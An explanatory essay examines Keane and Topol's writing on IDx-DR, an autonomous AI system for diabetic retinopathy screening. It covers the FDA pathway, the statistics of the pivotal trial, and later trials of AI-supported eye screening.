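# Pearse Keane and Eric Topol on Autonomous AI Diagnosis and Clinician Education

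## The authors, the device and the meaning of "autonomous"

Pearse Keane is a consultant ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who specialises in retinal imaging. In 2016 he started the hospital's research collaboration with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Eric Topol is a cardiologist at Scripps Research in La Jolla, California, and led a 2019 review for Britain's National Health Service on preparing its staff for digital medicine. They have written together about IDx-DR, a program that analyses photographs of the retina (the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye) and reports whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company IDx to sell it. It was the first AI product on the US market to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image.

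Their joint publications are:

- Keane and Topol (2018), *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* of 28 August 2018, printed alongside the trial that IDx had submitted to the FDA.
- Keane and Topol (2019), *Reinventing the eye exam*, an essay in *The Lancet* of December 2019.
- *AI-facilitated health care requires education of clinicians*, a *Lancet* essay of April 2021. Topol announced it with a post, which Links Medicus (2021) reprinted, calling the time ripe for teaching clinicians about deep learning.

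In the 2019 essay, they traced the eye technology that led to IDx-DR back to the medical lasers of the 1960s. They wrote that the software had already reached American grocery stores, while algorithms for glaucoma, congenital cataracts and the retinal disease of newborns were still at an early stage. Keane had used the essay's title for a talk at Brunel University a year earlier. The talk's disclosure slide, in Keane (2018), *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, listed consultancy for DeepMind and speaker fees from Topcon, which makes the only camera the FDA authorized for IDx-DR in 2018. The Topcon connection does not seem to have made him gentler, since the 2018 commentary cites the camera's price and the lack of alternatives as drawbacks of the product.

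### The disease and the measures of accuracy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by high blood sugar. It is the leading cause of vision impairment and blindness among working-age adults, according to the FDA announcement in Healthcare Innovation's *FDA permits marketing of artificial intelligence-based device* (2018). It progresses slowly, and people can have it while they still see normally. Doctors therefore recommend a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes, to find the damage while treatment can still save their sight. About half skip it, according to an IDx announcement carried by University of Iowa Research Park (2018). A test in the family doctor's office, where these patients already go, might reach some of them.

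Most software of this kind uses deep learning. A deep-learning program consists of layers of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes the results on. The first layer takes in the pixels of a photograph, and the last produces a score for disease. To set the weights, engineers run thousands of photographs that experts have already labelled through the program, compare each score with the label, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights so that later scores are closer to the labels. Keane and Topol trace the idea to the 1980s and credit its recent rise to graphics chips designed for video games, cloud computing and large labelled datasets. The developers also choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports disease. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

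Sensitivity and specificity describe that trade-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Suppose that 100 people take a test and 20 of them have the disease. If the test flags 18 of those 20 and clears 72 of the 80 healthy people, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. But 20 sick people is a small sample, and replacing one or two of them with other patients could have changed the sensitivity considerably. A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the study's estimate. For 18 out of 20, the usual 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. For 180 out of 200, which is also 90%, it runs from about 85% to 93%.

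### A visit with IDx-DR

The patient is an adult with diabetes who is seen in a primary care clinic and has not been diagnosed with retinopathy. According to Review of Optometry's *Artificial Intelligence Takes on Diabetic Retinopathy*, people who should go straight to a specialist instead include anyone with persistent blurred vision or floaters, anyone who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and pregnant women with diabetes.

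A member of the clinic's staff takes the photographs and needs no background in eye care. For the trial, IDx required operators who had never photographed an eye and gave them one four-hour course, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The camera has to be a Topcon NW400, which cost about $18,000 in 2018. The operator takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, which gives sharp central vision. The four pictures then go over the internet to a server.

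The software first checks whether the pictures are good enough to read. If they are not, the operator gets feedback on their quality and tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. In the trial, about 65% of participants had readable pictures on the first attempt, a fifth needed three retries, and 24% needed the drops.

The doctor has an answer within minutes, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018). Press accounts mostly mention two possible results. *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), from the American College of Physicians, says that the doctor should send the patient to an eye specialist if the software finds more than mild retinopathy, and that otherwise the patient should have another test in a year. The FDA summary includes a third result, insufficient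 quality. "More than mild" means moderate damage or worse, or swelling of the macula, so a patient with mild retinopathy gets a negative result.

What happens next depends on the clinic. After a positive result, the doctor should refer the patient immediately. After a failed test, the staff should retest or refer, because if the software cannot read an eye even with the pupil widened, the eye may have a cataract or advanced retinopathy. A patient with a negative result should come back for another test, and should still see an eye care provider about glaucoma, which IDx-DR does not test for.

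### What the FDA authorized

The FDA's decision of 11 April 2018 covers little beyond the visit just described. It applies to one disease and one camera, in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it limits sale to physicians or on their order. IDx went through the FDA's De Novo review. Keane and Topol, like most of the press, call the decision an approval, but strictly that term refers to the FDA's separate route for high-risk devices.

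De Novo review is for a new type of low- to moderate-risk device with no legally marketed equivalent. The company asks the FDA to create a category for the device. The FDA lists the ways such a device could do harm and sets a requirement to address each one. These requirements, called "special controls", apply to every later product in the category. The FDA grants the request if it finds that the controls give "reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness" of the device type, wording taken from a later De Novo letter about a glucose monitor.

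The harms listed for retinal software were missed disease, false alarms and bad photographs. The controls include accuracy data gathered under realistic conditions, a training programme for operators, evidence that the training works, warnings on the label, and a written protocol for changes to the software. The FDA worried most about missed disease, but accepted the risk partly because retinopathy advances slowly, so the next screening could still find it. That argument assumes that patients come back every year, but the device was needed because half of them don't.

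The FDA reviewed IDx-DR in three months, from 12 January to 11 April. When the company filed, University of Iowa (2018) reported that the FDA had named IDx-DR a "Breakthrough Device", a status that brings expedited review.

### Software that has stopped learning

IDx trained its software, fixed the diagnostic thresholds and locked the result before the trial began. Locked software always gives the same output for the same input, as any older diagnostic program does. Keane and Topol call it a prevalent misconception that a medical AI improves with every patient it sees. The mistake is understandable, because the FDA's own regulation defines this category of device as software with "an adaptive algorithm".

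The trial results apply to the product on sale because IDx-DR is locked. If it had kept learning, the published accuracy would describe a version that no longer existed. Locking does not quite guarantee that a patient will always get the same answer, because no two photographs are identical. IDx tested this by putting 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, with different operators and cameras. Twenty-three got the same answer every time, and the other got one result that differed from the rest.

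The company can still change the software, but only in steps. Under the change protocol, any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new FDA submission. Updates went through such reviews in 2021 and 2022, and for the 2022 version the company tested the new software on images from the original trial, according to the FDA summary at Innolitics. Keane and Topol guessed that regulators might need some years to cope with algorithms that learn case by case, and after more than eight years regulators are still not ready. The FDA can now agree in advance to a defined list of changes, which is much more limited than continuous learning. Even so, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for the newest product in the category, a retinopathy system called iPredict-DR that was cleared in July 2026, shows no such plan.

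### Is it autonomous?

Keane and Topol also object to the word "autonomous". "This is not really an 'autonomous system'", they write, "since someone needs to acquire the image". This is inconsistent with their opening paragraph, where they call IDx-DR "fully autonomous".

The usual reply is that "autonomous" describes the clinical judgement, regardless of who operates the camera. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* likewise describes the novelty as a screening decision that no clinician has to confirm by interpreting the image. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use for billing, has since included the distinction in its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025). The taxonomy defines a machine's work as autonomous when it interprets data and reaches clinically meaningful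 conclusions without a physician or other qualified professional taking part at the time. This work "may or may not include acquisition" of the data, and the AMA's example of an autonomous service is retinal imaging. The May 2026 revision, in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, keeps the clause about acquisition.

The objection therefore fails as a point about the meaning of "autonomous". A laboratory analyser is still automatic when a nurse has drawn the blood. In fairness to Keane and Topol, they had no agreed definition to work from in 2018, because the AMA introduced its taxonomy only in 2021.

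The AMA's scheme also limits the meaning of "autonomous". It has three levels, and at the lowest the software recommends a diagnosis or an action while a physician decides whether to follow it. IDx-DR seems to belong at this level because it recommends a referral and, under the label's warnings, the physician reviews the result and advises the patient. Dr. Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the taxonomy, says in AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that such devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

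The stronger part of the objection is Keane and Topol's question about who will take the pictures, which no definition of "autonomous" can answer. Manufacturers have treated this as a problem and made the job easier, but a clinic still has to pay someone to do it. AEYE Health paired its system, AEYE-DS, with a handheld camera, and in the two studies that the FDA (2024) summarized, novice operators got a usable result from 99% of participants, about nine in ten of them without eye drops. The maker of iPredict-DR tells Fierce Biotech, in *iHealthScreen garners FDA nod AI backed dx spot mild diabetic retinopathy*, that any minimally skilled health worker can run its product.

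### Did later systems face a higher bar?

After describing the De Novo route, Keane and Topol predict that the bar for the next retinopathy systems "is likely to be higher". They give no further reason, and the route itself suggested the opposite. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted that the decision opened the 510(k) pathway to later products. Under 510(k), a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

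The seven later decisions in the category, from August 2020 to July 2026, all went through 510(k). The first was for Eyenuk's EyeArt, which used IDx-DR as its predicate. According to the FDA summary at Innolitics, Eyenuk had designed its trial for a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. IDx's earlier authorization let Eyenuk take the easier 510(k) route instead. IDx-DR also served as the predicate for its own 2021 update. Eyenuk compared its 2023 version with the earlier EyeArt, according to Innolitics, and AEYE Health compared its handheld version with the earlier AEYE-DS.

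An easier route could still have come with stricter evidence requirements. The special controls required newcomers to produce clinical data, and the figures from three of the decisions can be compared.

| System and decision | Route and predicate | People | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, April 2018 | De Novo, none | 819 analysed | 87% | 90% |
| EyeArt, August 2020 | 510(k), IDx-DR | 655 analysed | 93–100% across four groups | 85–92% across four groups |
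| AEYE-DS with handheld camera, April 2024 | 510(k), earlier AEYE-DS | 317 and 362 enrolled in two studies | 92% and 93% | 94% and 89% |

Reported sensitivity is higher for the newer systems, but the comparison is rough because Eyenuk counted eyes and IDx counted people. The newer systems' studies were also smaller. The lower confidence bounds for AEYE-DS's sensitivity are 79% and 80%, slightly below IDx-DR's 82%. EyeArt offers an additional result for vision-threatening disease, but Eyenuk chose to claim that, and the FDA had not required it of newcomers.

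Some successors fared worse than IDx-DR, but only on review time. The first AEYE-DS review ran from April to November 2022, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, and the FDA took more than seven months to review iPredict-DR. IDx-DR's review took three months, but under an expedited programme. On this record the prediction was wrong, because the FDA made the procedure easier without visibly demanding stronger evidence.

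IDx-DR is still a current product, though its maker is now called Digital Diagnostics and the software LumineticsCore. AI for Medical, a catalogue of clinical AI products, listed it under its new name in May 2026. That month, FDA's *TPLC* page, which tracks device types after they reach the market, showed one adverse-event report for the whole category. The report was filed in 2025 and concerned glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The low count offers little reassurance about missed retinopathy, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to report anything.

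## How to judge the accuracy trial

The FDA relied mainly on one accuracy trial, which IDx paid for. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from 900 adults with diabetes, enrolled at ten primary care sites across the United States between January and July 2017. In their commentary, Keane and Topol call the study a milestone because it was prospective. The researchers recruited patients first and then tested a finished product on them in ordinary clinics, whereas most earlier work had run research software on stored photographs. Keane and Topol also criticise the trial's statistics and the range of patients it covered. Most of their criticisms hold up, but the best-known one rests on a misleading label in the paper, and checking the arithmetic reveals a problem they missed.

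### How the trial worked

Each participant had two sets of pictures taken in one visit. A clinic staff member took the first set for IDx-DR. A certified eye photographer then widened the pupils and took a second, stereo set that covered more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the macula.

The second set went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded retinopathy for many of the big diabetes studies. Three readers graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. They used the ETDRS scale, the research standard for retinopathy. A person counted as diseased if the worse eye reached level 35 or had macular swelling. An outside firm held the software and the images until the data were final, so IDx could not adjust anything.

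Too few people with disease enrolled at first, so partway through the trial the sites began to seek out people with poorly controlled diabetes, as the protocol had planned. These were mainly people whose HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, was above 9%. Of the 819 people in the final analysis, 319 were recruited this way, and 101 of them (32%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500. Abràmoff and colleagues present the overall rate of 24% as the rate in a representative sample, but 19% is probably closer to what a clinic would see.

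Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. Forty of those had no grade from the reading centre and another 33 got no result from the software, which left 819 people with both.

| Measure | Count | Raw figure | Paper's headline figure (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
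| Usable images | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%) |

The FDA announced the raw figures. The Hospitalist repeated them but wrongly stated that the software looks for mild disease. The paper's headline figures come from a regression model. For sensitivity, the raw and modeled figures barely differ, because the model in effect adds half a person each to the detected and missed cases, turning 173 out of 198 into 173.5 out of 199. For specificity, the model estimates the result for people recruited without enrichment, among whom the software raised fewer false alarms. The FDA's decision summary at Innolitics describes both figures as corrected for enrichment, but the researchers planned no such correction for sensitivity.

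That omission matters more than the half person. The researchers enriched the sample partly to include more people with severe disease, which is easier to detect. The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above, so all 25 people it missed had lower grades. In a clinic where most cases have these lower grades, sensitivity could well be below 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant link between HbA1c and sensitivity, but the trial included only 198 people with the disease, so they could easily have missed a modest link.

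### The 85% target

Keane and Topol point out that the sensitivity target was 85.0% and that the confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below it. The trial therefore could not exclude a true sensitivity of, say, 83%.

This is correct, but the researchers had not set out to exclude it. In their methods section they define success as rejecting the hypothesis that sensitivity is below 75% (77.5% for specificity), with at most a 2.5% risk of a false success. In practice, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 75%, and 81.8% clears that easily. The 85% was the alternative they planned for when they worked out how many patients to recruit. The standard formula for telling a true sensitivity of 85% from a floor of 75% is

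n = (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 149

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk of a false success, and 1.04 corresponds to an 85% chance of success if the software really is that good. The paper's stated requirement is 149 people with disease.

The trial therefore passed the test its researchers had specified. Their wording still invited the criticism, because they called 85% a "superiority endpoint" in the abstract and the results table, and most readers would take that to mean that the whole interval should lie above 85%. The software would have had to flag about 179 of the 198 people to meet that standard. The researchers do not seem to have replied to the commentary, but they later changed their wording. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested a successor with a handheld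 camera and described the established criteria as "non-inferiority endpoints".

A better objection is that 75% is a low minimum, since a test at that level misses one sick person in four. In defence, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly did worse, catching 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. AEYE Health later set a higher acceptance threshold of 82% in its 2022 submission, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*.

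### The forty people without a grade

The researchers analysed only people with a valid result from both the software and the reading centre, although they call their design "intent-to-screen", which suggests that everyone who entered the trial is included. Keane and Topol object that the analysis left out forty people whose pictures the reading centre could not grade.

Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by assuming that the reading centre would have contradicted the software on all forty people, so that everyone the software had cleared was sick and everyone it had flagged was healthy. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7%. They do not say how many of the forty the software had cleared, but only 16 gives that figure. The 173 correct detections stay the same, and each cleared person adds one to the number of sick people, so with the half-person adjustment, sensitivity is 173.5 ÷ (199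 + 16) = 80.7%.

Keane and Topol note that the worst-case result, 80.7%, is below the 85% target. Far fewer misses than the worst case assumes would also bring the result below the target, since six extra misses make 173 out of 204, or 84.8%. According to the paper, however, the worst-case interval, 76.7% to 84.2%, still lies above the 75% floor.

The worst-case interval looks wrong. It is narrower than the main one (7.5 points against 9.4), although the sample is hardly larger and a lower sensitivity should make the interval wider. The usual calculation for this kind of model takes the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(173.5 ÷ 41.5) for the worst case, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/173.5 + 1/41.5), and converts the results back to percentages. This method reproduces the published 81.8% to 91.2% for the main result but gives about 74.9% to 85.4% for the worst case. On that calculation, the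 trial would narrowly miss its own floor, which is more serious than missing the 85%.

The worst case is very unlikely, though. Among people with grades, only 25 of the 581 whom the software cleared were sick, or about 4%. That rate would mean about one extra miss among the 16. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the people left out of the analysis had worse eyes. Of these, 48% had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of those analysed. A few extra misses would put the estimate close to 85%, well above 75%.

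The commentary omits the 33 people whose pictures the software could not read. The FDA's summary of the product's 2022 update, in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, includes a worst case for this group, with slightly different counts. Treating all of them as errors lowers the original software's sensitivity to 85.2% (173 of 203) and its specificity to 85.9%. This is harsher than real use, where a patient without a result should get a retest or a referral.

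### How many referrals are correct

In the trial, 173 of the 238 people whom the software flagged had the disease, so 73% of referrals would have been correct. Savoy's *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2020), an appraisal for family doctors, rightly gives this figure together with the 24% disease rate, because the share of correct referrals falls when the disease is rarer. It was rarer in AEYE Health's first trial, where 57 of 462 people (12%) had more than mild retinopathy, according to Innolitics.

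Suppose that a clinic tests 1,000 patients with software that has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Disease rate 24% | Disease rate 12% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 240 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 104 |
| Missed | 31 | 16 |
| Flagged without the disease | 76 | 88 |
| All referrals | 285 | 192 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 73% | 54% |
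| Share of negative results that are correct | 96% | 98% |

At the lower rate, almost half of the referrals are unnecessary, even though the software is as accurate as before, because there are fewer sick people to find and more healthy people who can set off a false alarm. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm, because a specialist examines the patient before any treatment. That is fair for the patient, but where specialist appointments are scarce, the 88 people in the right-hand column take places that others need.

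### Severe disease, other diseases and earlier retinopathy

Keane and Topol call the trial relatively small and say that it is "not really possible to draw conclusions" about the most severe, sight-threatening retinopathy. Small trials are still normal in this field. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues needed three trials of AEYE-DS to exceed 1,200 patients.

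The commentary slightly overstates the doubt about the software's accuracy on severe disease. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, and the confidence interval (86.2% to 99.9%) rules out a very low sensitivity. The doubt is justified for proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow. The software flagged all 16 cases, but with so few people that result is compatible with a true sensitivity of only 79%. It also flagged 16 of the 19 people whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula, with a confidence interval from 60% to 97%.

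Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, later tested the European version, which sorts patients into four grades, on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Its sensitivity for severe retinopathy was an encouraging 94.4% among patients with readable pictures. But only 63.4% of all patients got a result, because the staff used no eye drops and could not retake pictures after submitting them. The American trial got results for 96% of patients only by using retakes and drops. Severe disease also made pictures harder to get, and 37% of the German patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye had no complete set.

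IDx-DR can report only on retinopathy, so it can miss other eye diseases. The Wisconsin readers noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people, and deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration in 26. The software flagged 5 of the first group and 13 of the second as having retinopathy, and cleared the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the people it cleared had glaucoma. They say they did not design the trial to measure detection of glaucoma or macular degeneration because early detection has proven benefits for retinopathy but not for either of these diseases.

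The reply is reasonable for those two diseases. It does not cover retinal detachment or melanoma of the eye, which Keane and Topol also mention and which are too rare for a trial of this size to assess. Savoy warns that patients may miss a diagnosis if they or their doctors put off a full eye exam. That risk applies to people who would have had the exam but skip it after a negative test result, not to those who would never have gone.

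The trial also left out people with eye symptoms, earlier retinal treatment or a diagnosis of serious retinal disease. Keane and Topol see a practical difficulty, because patients with retinopathy often miss appointments and may not know what treatment they have had. A clinic that relies on their memory will test some people for whom the trial provides no accuracy figures. Hunfeld and colleagues did not exclude such patients, and the staff could not get a full set of pictures from about a third of those with earlier laser treatment. If the clinic follows the label, some of these people would at least be referred.

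### Why earlier studies scored higher

In 2016, the year before the trial, an almost identical version of IDx-DR reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Google's study that year also used stored photographs, and its software scored above 96% for sensitivity and 93% for specificity, according to *Advances in Structural and Functional Retinal Imaging and Biomarkers for Early Detection*. Keane and Topol consider the drop in the IDx trial unsurprising, since results from "looking backwards" at datasets are unlikely to match results in a clinic.

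Abràmoff and colleagues give more specific reasons. In the laboratory study, the experts graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed, so neither was marked down for missing disease that was outside the frame or visible only in stereo. In the trial, the Wisconsin readers had wider stereo pictures taken by professional photographers, while the software worked with pictures taken by the clinics' newly trained staff. The researchers also say their prospective, intent-to-screen design reduced selection bias compared with a laboratory study.

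The successor trial shows how much the measured detection rate depends on the reference. Abràmoff and colleagues in 2024 compared the same software's output with two sets of grades from Wisconsin. The software detected 97.3% of the eyes that readers graded as diseased from the handheld camera's pictures alone, but only 79.6% of those graded as diseased by the full reference, which used wide stereo photographs and OCT. Readers with only the handheld pictures caught 67.2% of the eyes diseased by the full reference, so much of the shortfall came from the camera.

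Both figures come from one prospective trial, so retrospective design cannot explain the gap between them. Prospective trials can also produce high scores against a demanding reference. According to Innolitics, EyeArt scored higher than IDx-DR against grades from the same Wisconsin centre. Keane and Topol were right to distrust the retrospective scores, but they put too much weight on whether a study was retrospective or prospective and too little on what the experts were allowed to see.

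### Reporting standards

Keane and Topol complain that researchers have often reported diagnostic accuracy studies badly. They ask authors to follow STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist of what a paper on a diagnostic test should report, and ask its maintainers to update it regularly. A version for AI came seven years after they wrote. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that without AI-specific guidance, doctors and regulators were poorly equipped to judge such studies or compare their accuracy figures.

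Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* in September 2025. They consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items on the 2015 checklist. They ask authors to describe their datasets, the AI system and how they evaluated it, and to consider whether the algorithm is biased against any group. A review from April 2026, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, warns that the longer checklist may put researchers off, and that it will work only if journals and regulators adopt it.

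The reporting faults in the IDx trial had little to do with AI. The results table shows 85% next to the sensitivity, while the 75% floor appears only in the methods section. The paper never gives the software's results for the forty ungraded people, and the FDA's summary at Innolitics gives their number as 40 in one place and 35 in another. Any diagnostic study could have the same faults, and the ordinary parts of the checklist are the most likely to prevent them.

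## Whether the system helps patients and reaches clinics

Keane and Topol's commentary centres on the difference between diagnosing accurately and helping patients. Even if IDx-DR is as accurate as its trial suggests, it may not save anyone's sight, because a patient with a positive result still has to see a specialist and get treatment in time. The IDx trial compared the software with a reading centre on pictures from a single visit, so it could not measure what happened to patients afterwards. Keane and Topol ask for interventional trials to find out whether people who go through the system end up with good vision, or at least vision no worse than they would otherwise have had. They accept that randomized trials "may not be feasible or warranted in every case".

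### The mammography precedent

Keane and Topol cite computer-aided detection (CAD) as a warning. This software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Insurers were paying extra for CAD although it had no established benefit to women. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues published a large comparison of mammograms read with and without the software. Keane and Topol quote their conclusion that CAD "does not improve diagnostic accuracy of mammography and may result in missed cancers".

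The analogy between CAD and IDx-DR holds for the order of events. The regulator approved CAD, insurers paid for it, and it was routine for years before a large study showed that it wasn't helping. The analogy is a weaker guide to how IDx-DR might fail. CAD marked mammograms for a radiologist who would have read them anyway, and who could come to rely on the marks or learn to ignore them. IDx-DR makes its diagnosis without such a reader. The women were also being screened with or without CAD, whereas about half of people with diabetes skip their eye exam and would often go untested if they weren't offered an imperfect test like IDx-DR.

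The comparison with CAD is also imperfect because Lehman and colleagues measured accuracy, and found that CAD did not make radiologists more accurate. The episode is therefore a good reason to test software with the people who will use it, but it is little evidence about whether an accurate test improves sight.

A closer modern parallel to CAD is EyeFM, which assists ophthalmologists, and the randomized evidence on it is much better. EyeFM is a foundation model, a large network trained on varied data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its developers trained it on 14.5 million eye images paired with clinical text. In August 2025, *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*, by Wu, Qian and colleagues including Keane, reported a trial with 668 people at high risk of retinal disease. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to 16 ophthalmologists, eight working with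 EyeFM and eight without. The assisted doctors made the correct diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, against 75.4% for the others, and the correct referral decision in 92.2%, against 80.5%. Their patients also followed referral advice more often (33.7% against 20.2%).

With only eight doctors in each group, a few unusually good or bad ones could account for some of that gap. Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, add that the trial took place at a single centre in China and did not assess long-term vision. They plausibly attribute the improvement to the doctors being better at confirming that an eye was normal and EyeFM being better at spotting disease.

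### The Tanzanian trial

EyeFM improved what a specialist concluded about a patient. In Tanzania, researchers tested whether software could get more patients to a specialist at all.

In the Kilimanjaro region, screening staff photograph patients' retinas and take the pictures on a laptop to the eye hospital, where a trainee ophthalmologist grades them. Patients who need a specialist are told by text message or phone some weeks later. Only 42% of those referred were attending, according to the registration of a trial of AI-supported screening (ISRCTN, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*). For half of the trial's participants, a program called SELENA+ graded the pictures on the spot, and a member of the screening team explained the result face to face. Keane co-wrote the trial's protocol (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence-supported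 diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*) and its results paper, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026.

The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) announced the results in October 2026. The trial included 2,378 people in a screening programme across 24 hospitals, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Among those with referable retinopathy, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks of AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, or roughly one extra person in every six. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so after AI-supported screening and 36.9 days after standard screening, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

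An important strength of the design is that graders certified in Britain were to reread all the photographs and determine who had referable disease. If SELENA+ wrongly cleared a patient, that patient still counted in the AI group's total, usually as someone who had not attended.

But the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the counselling. The counselling followed the same format in both groups, but one group received it immediately and in person, and the other received it weeks later by phone. The International Centre for Eye Health accepts that this may explain part of the difference in results. Immediate counselling requires an immediate result, which the software supplied, but a trained person can supply one too. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) examines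 a programme in Dominica, in the Caribbean, whose field grader read the pictures at the clinic and then counselled the patients. The case for AI is stronger where such graders are scarce, as they are in Tanzania.

The eight-week limit also favoured the AI group. It ran from screening, and patients in the standard group typically waited two to four weeks for their result, which left them less time to attend. Some of them may have attended after the eight weeks. In a slow disease, attending a month late matters much less than never attending, but the eight-week figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

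Attending a clinic also does not necessarily preserve a patient's vision, and the trial's registered outcomes include first treatments and a modelled estimate of cost-effectiveness but no measurement of eyesight. In the AI group, 64% of people with referable disease still did not reach the clinic within eight weeks. Even so, this is the kind of trial Keane and Topol asked for, and the result was good enough that Tanzania's health ministry has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions.

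### Other trials, and the missing evidence on sight

A smaller trial in Rwanda, called RAIDERS, comes closer to isolating the effect of a fast result. The researchers randomized 275 people whom the software had already flagged. One group got their results immediately, and the other waited for a human to grade the pictures. Attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the finding would be fragile on its own, but it is fairly convincing together with the Tanzanian result.

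In the United States, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI eye exam at the diabetes clinic with the usual instruction to see an eye doctor. Michael Abràmoff, who led the IDx trial, was a co-author. Patients in the AI group got a result in ten minutes, according to *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*. The gain in follow-up is more informative than the gain in screening, which was almost certain because these patients were already at the clinic.

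Much of the gain in screening may come from the camera's location, with or without AI. Triple-S, a Puerto Rican health insurer, cites a randomized trial of telemedicine screening, in which a clinic sends photographs to a remote reader. In that trial, 95% of the telemedicine group were screened, compared with 44% of the group told to have a traditional exam.

Evidence from routine care is weaker. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 adults whom Johns Hopkins primary care sites had referred to its eye institute, either by a doctor or after an AI test. The AI route seemed to improve access to eye care for African-American patients. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two routes, and someone who has just had a positive test has more reason to attend than someone due for a routine check. Leong and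 colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

None of these trials, including the one on EyeFM, measured whether patients kept more of their sight. That benefit is inferred from evidence that early treatment of retinopathy improves outcomes, that the software finds most cases that need a specialist, and that more patients reach a specialist when they get the result immediately. The gain could shrink at any of these steps, for instance if the specialist clinic has no capacity to treat the extra patients.

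A trial that directly tested whether AI-supported screening prevents sight loss would have to be very large. If 2% of people in ordinary screening lost sight over five years, and AI-supported screening lowered this to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nine times as many as in the Tanzanian trial, and researchers would have to follow them for five years. Keane and Topol's concession about feasibility therefore looks fair. Counting how many patients get treatment is a reasonable compromise, since treatment is more closely linked to sight than attendance is, and measuring it takes months rather than years.

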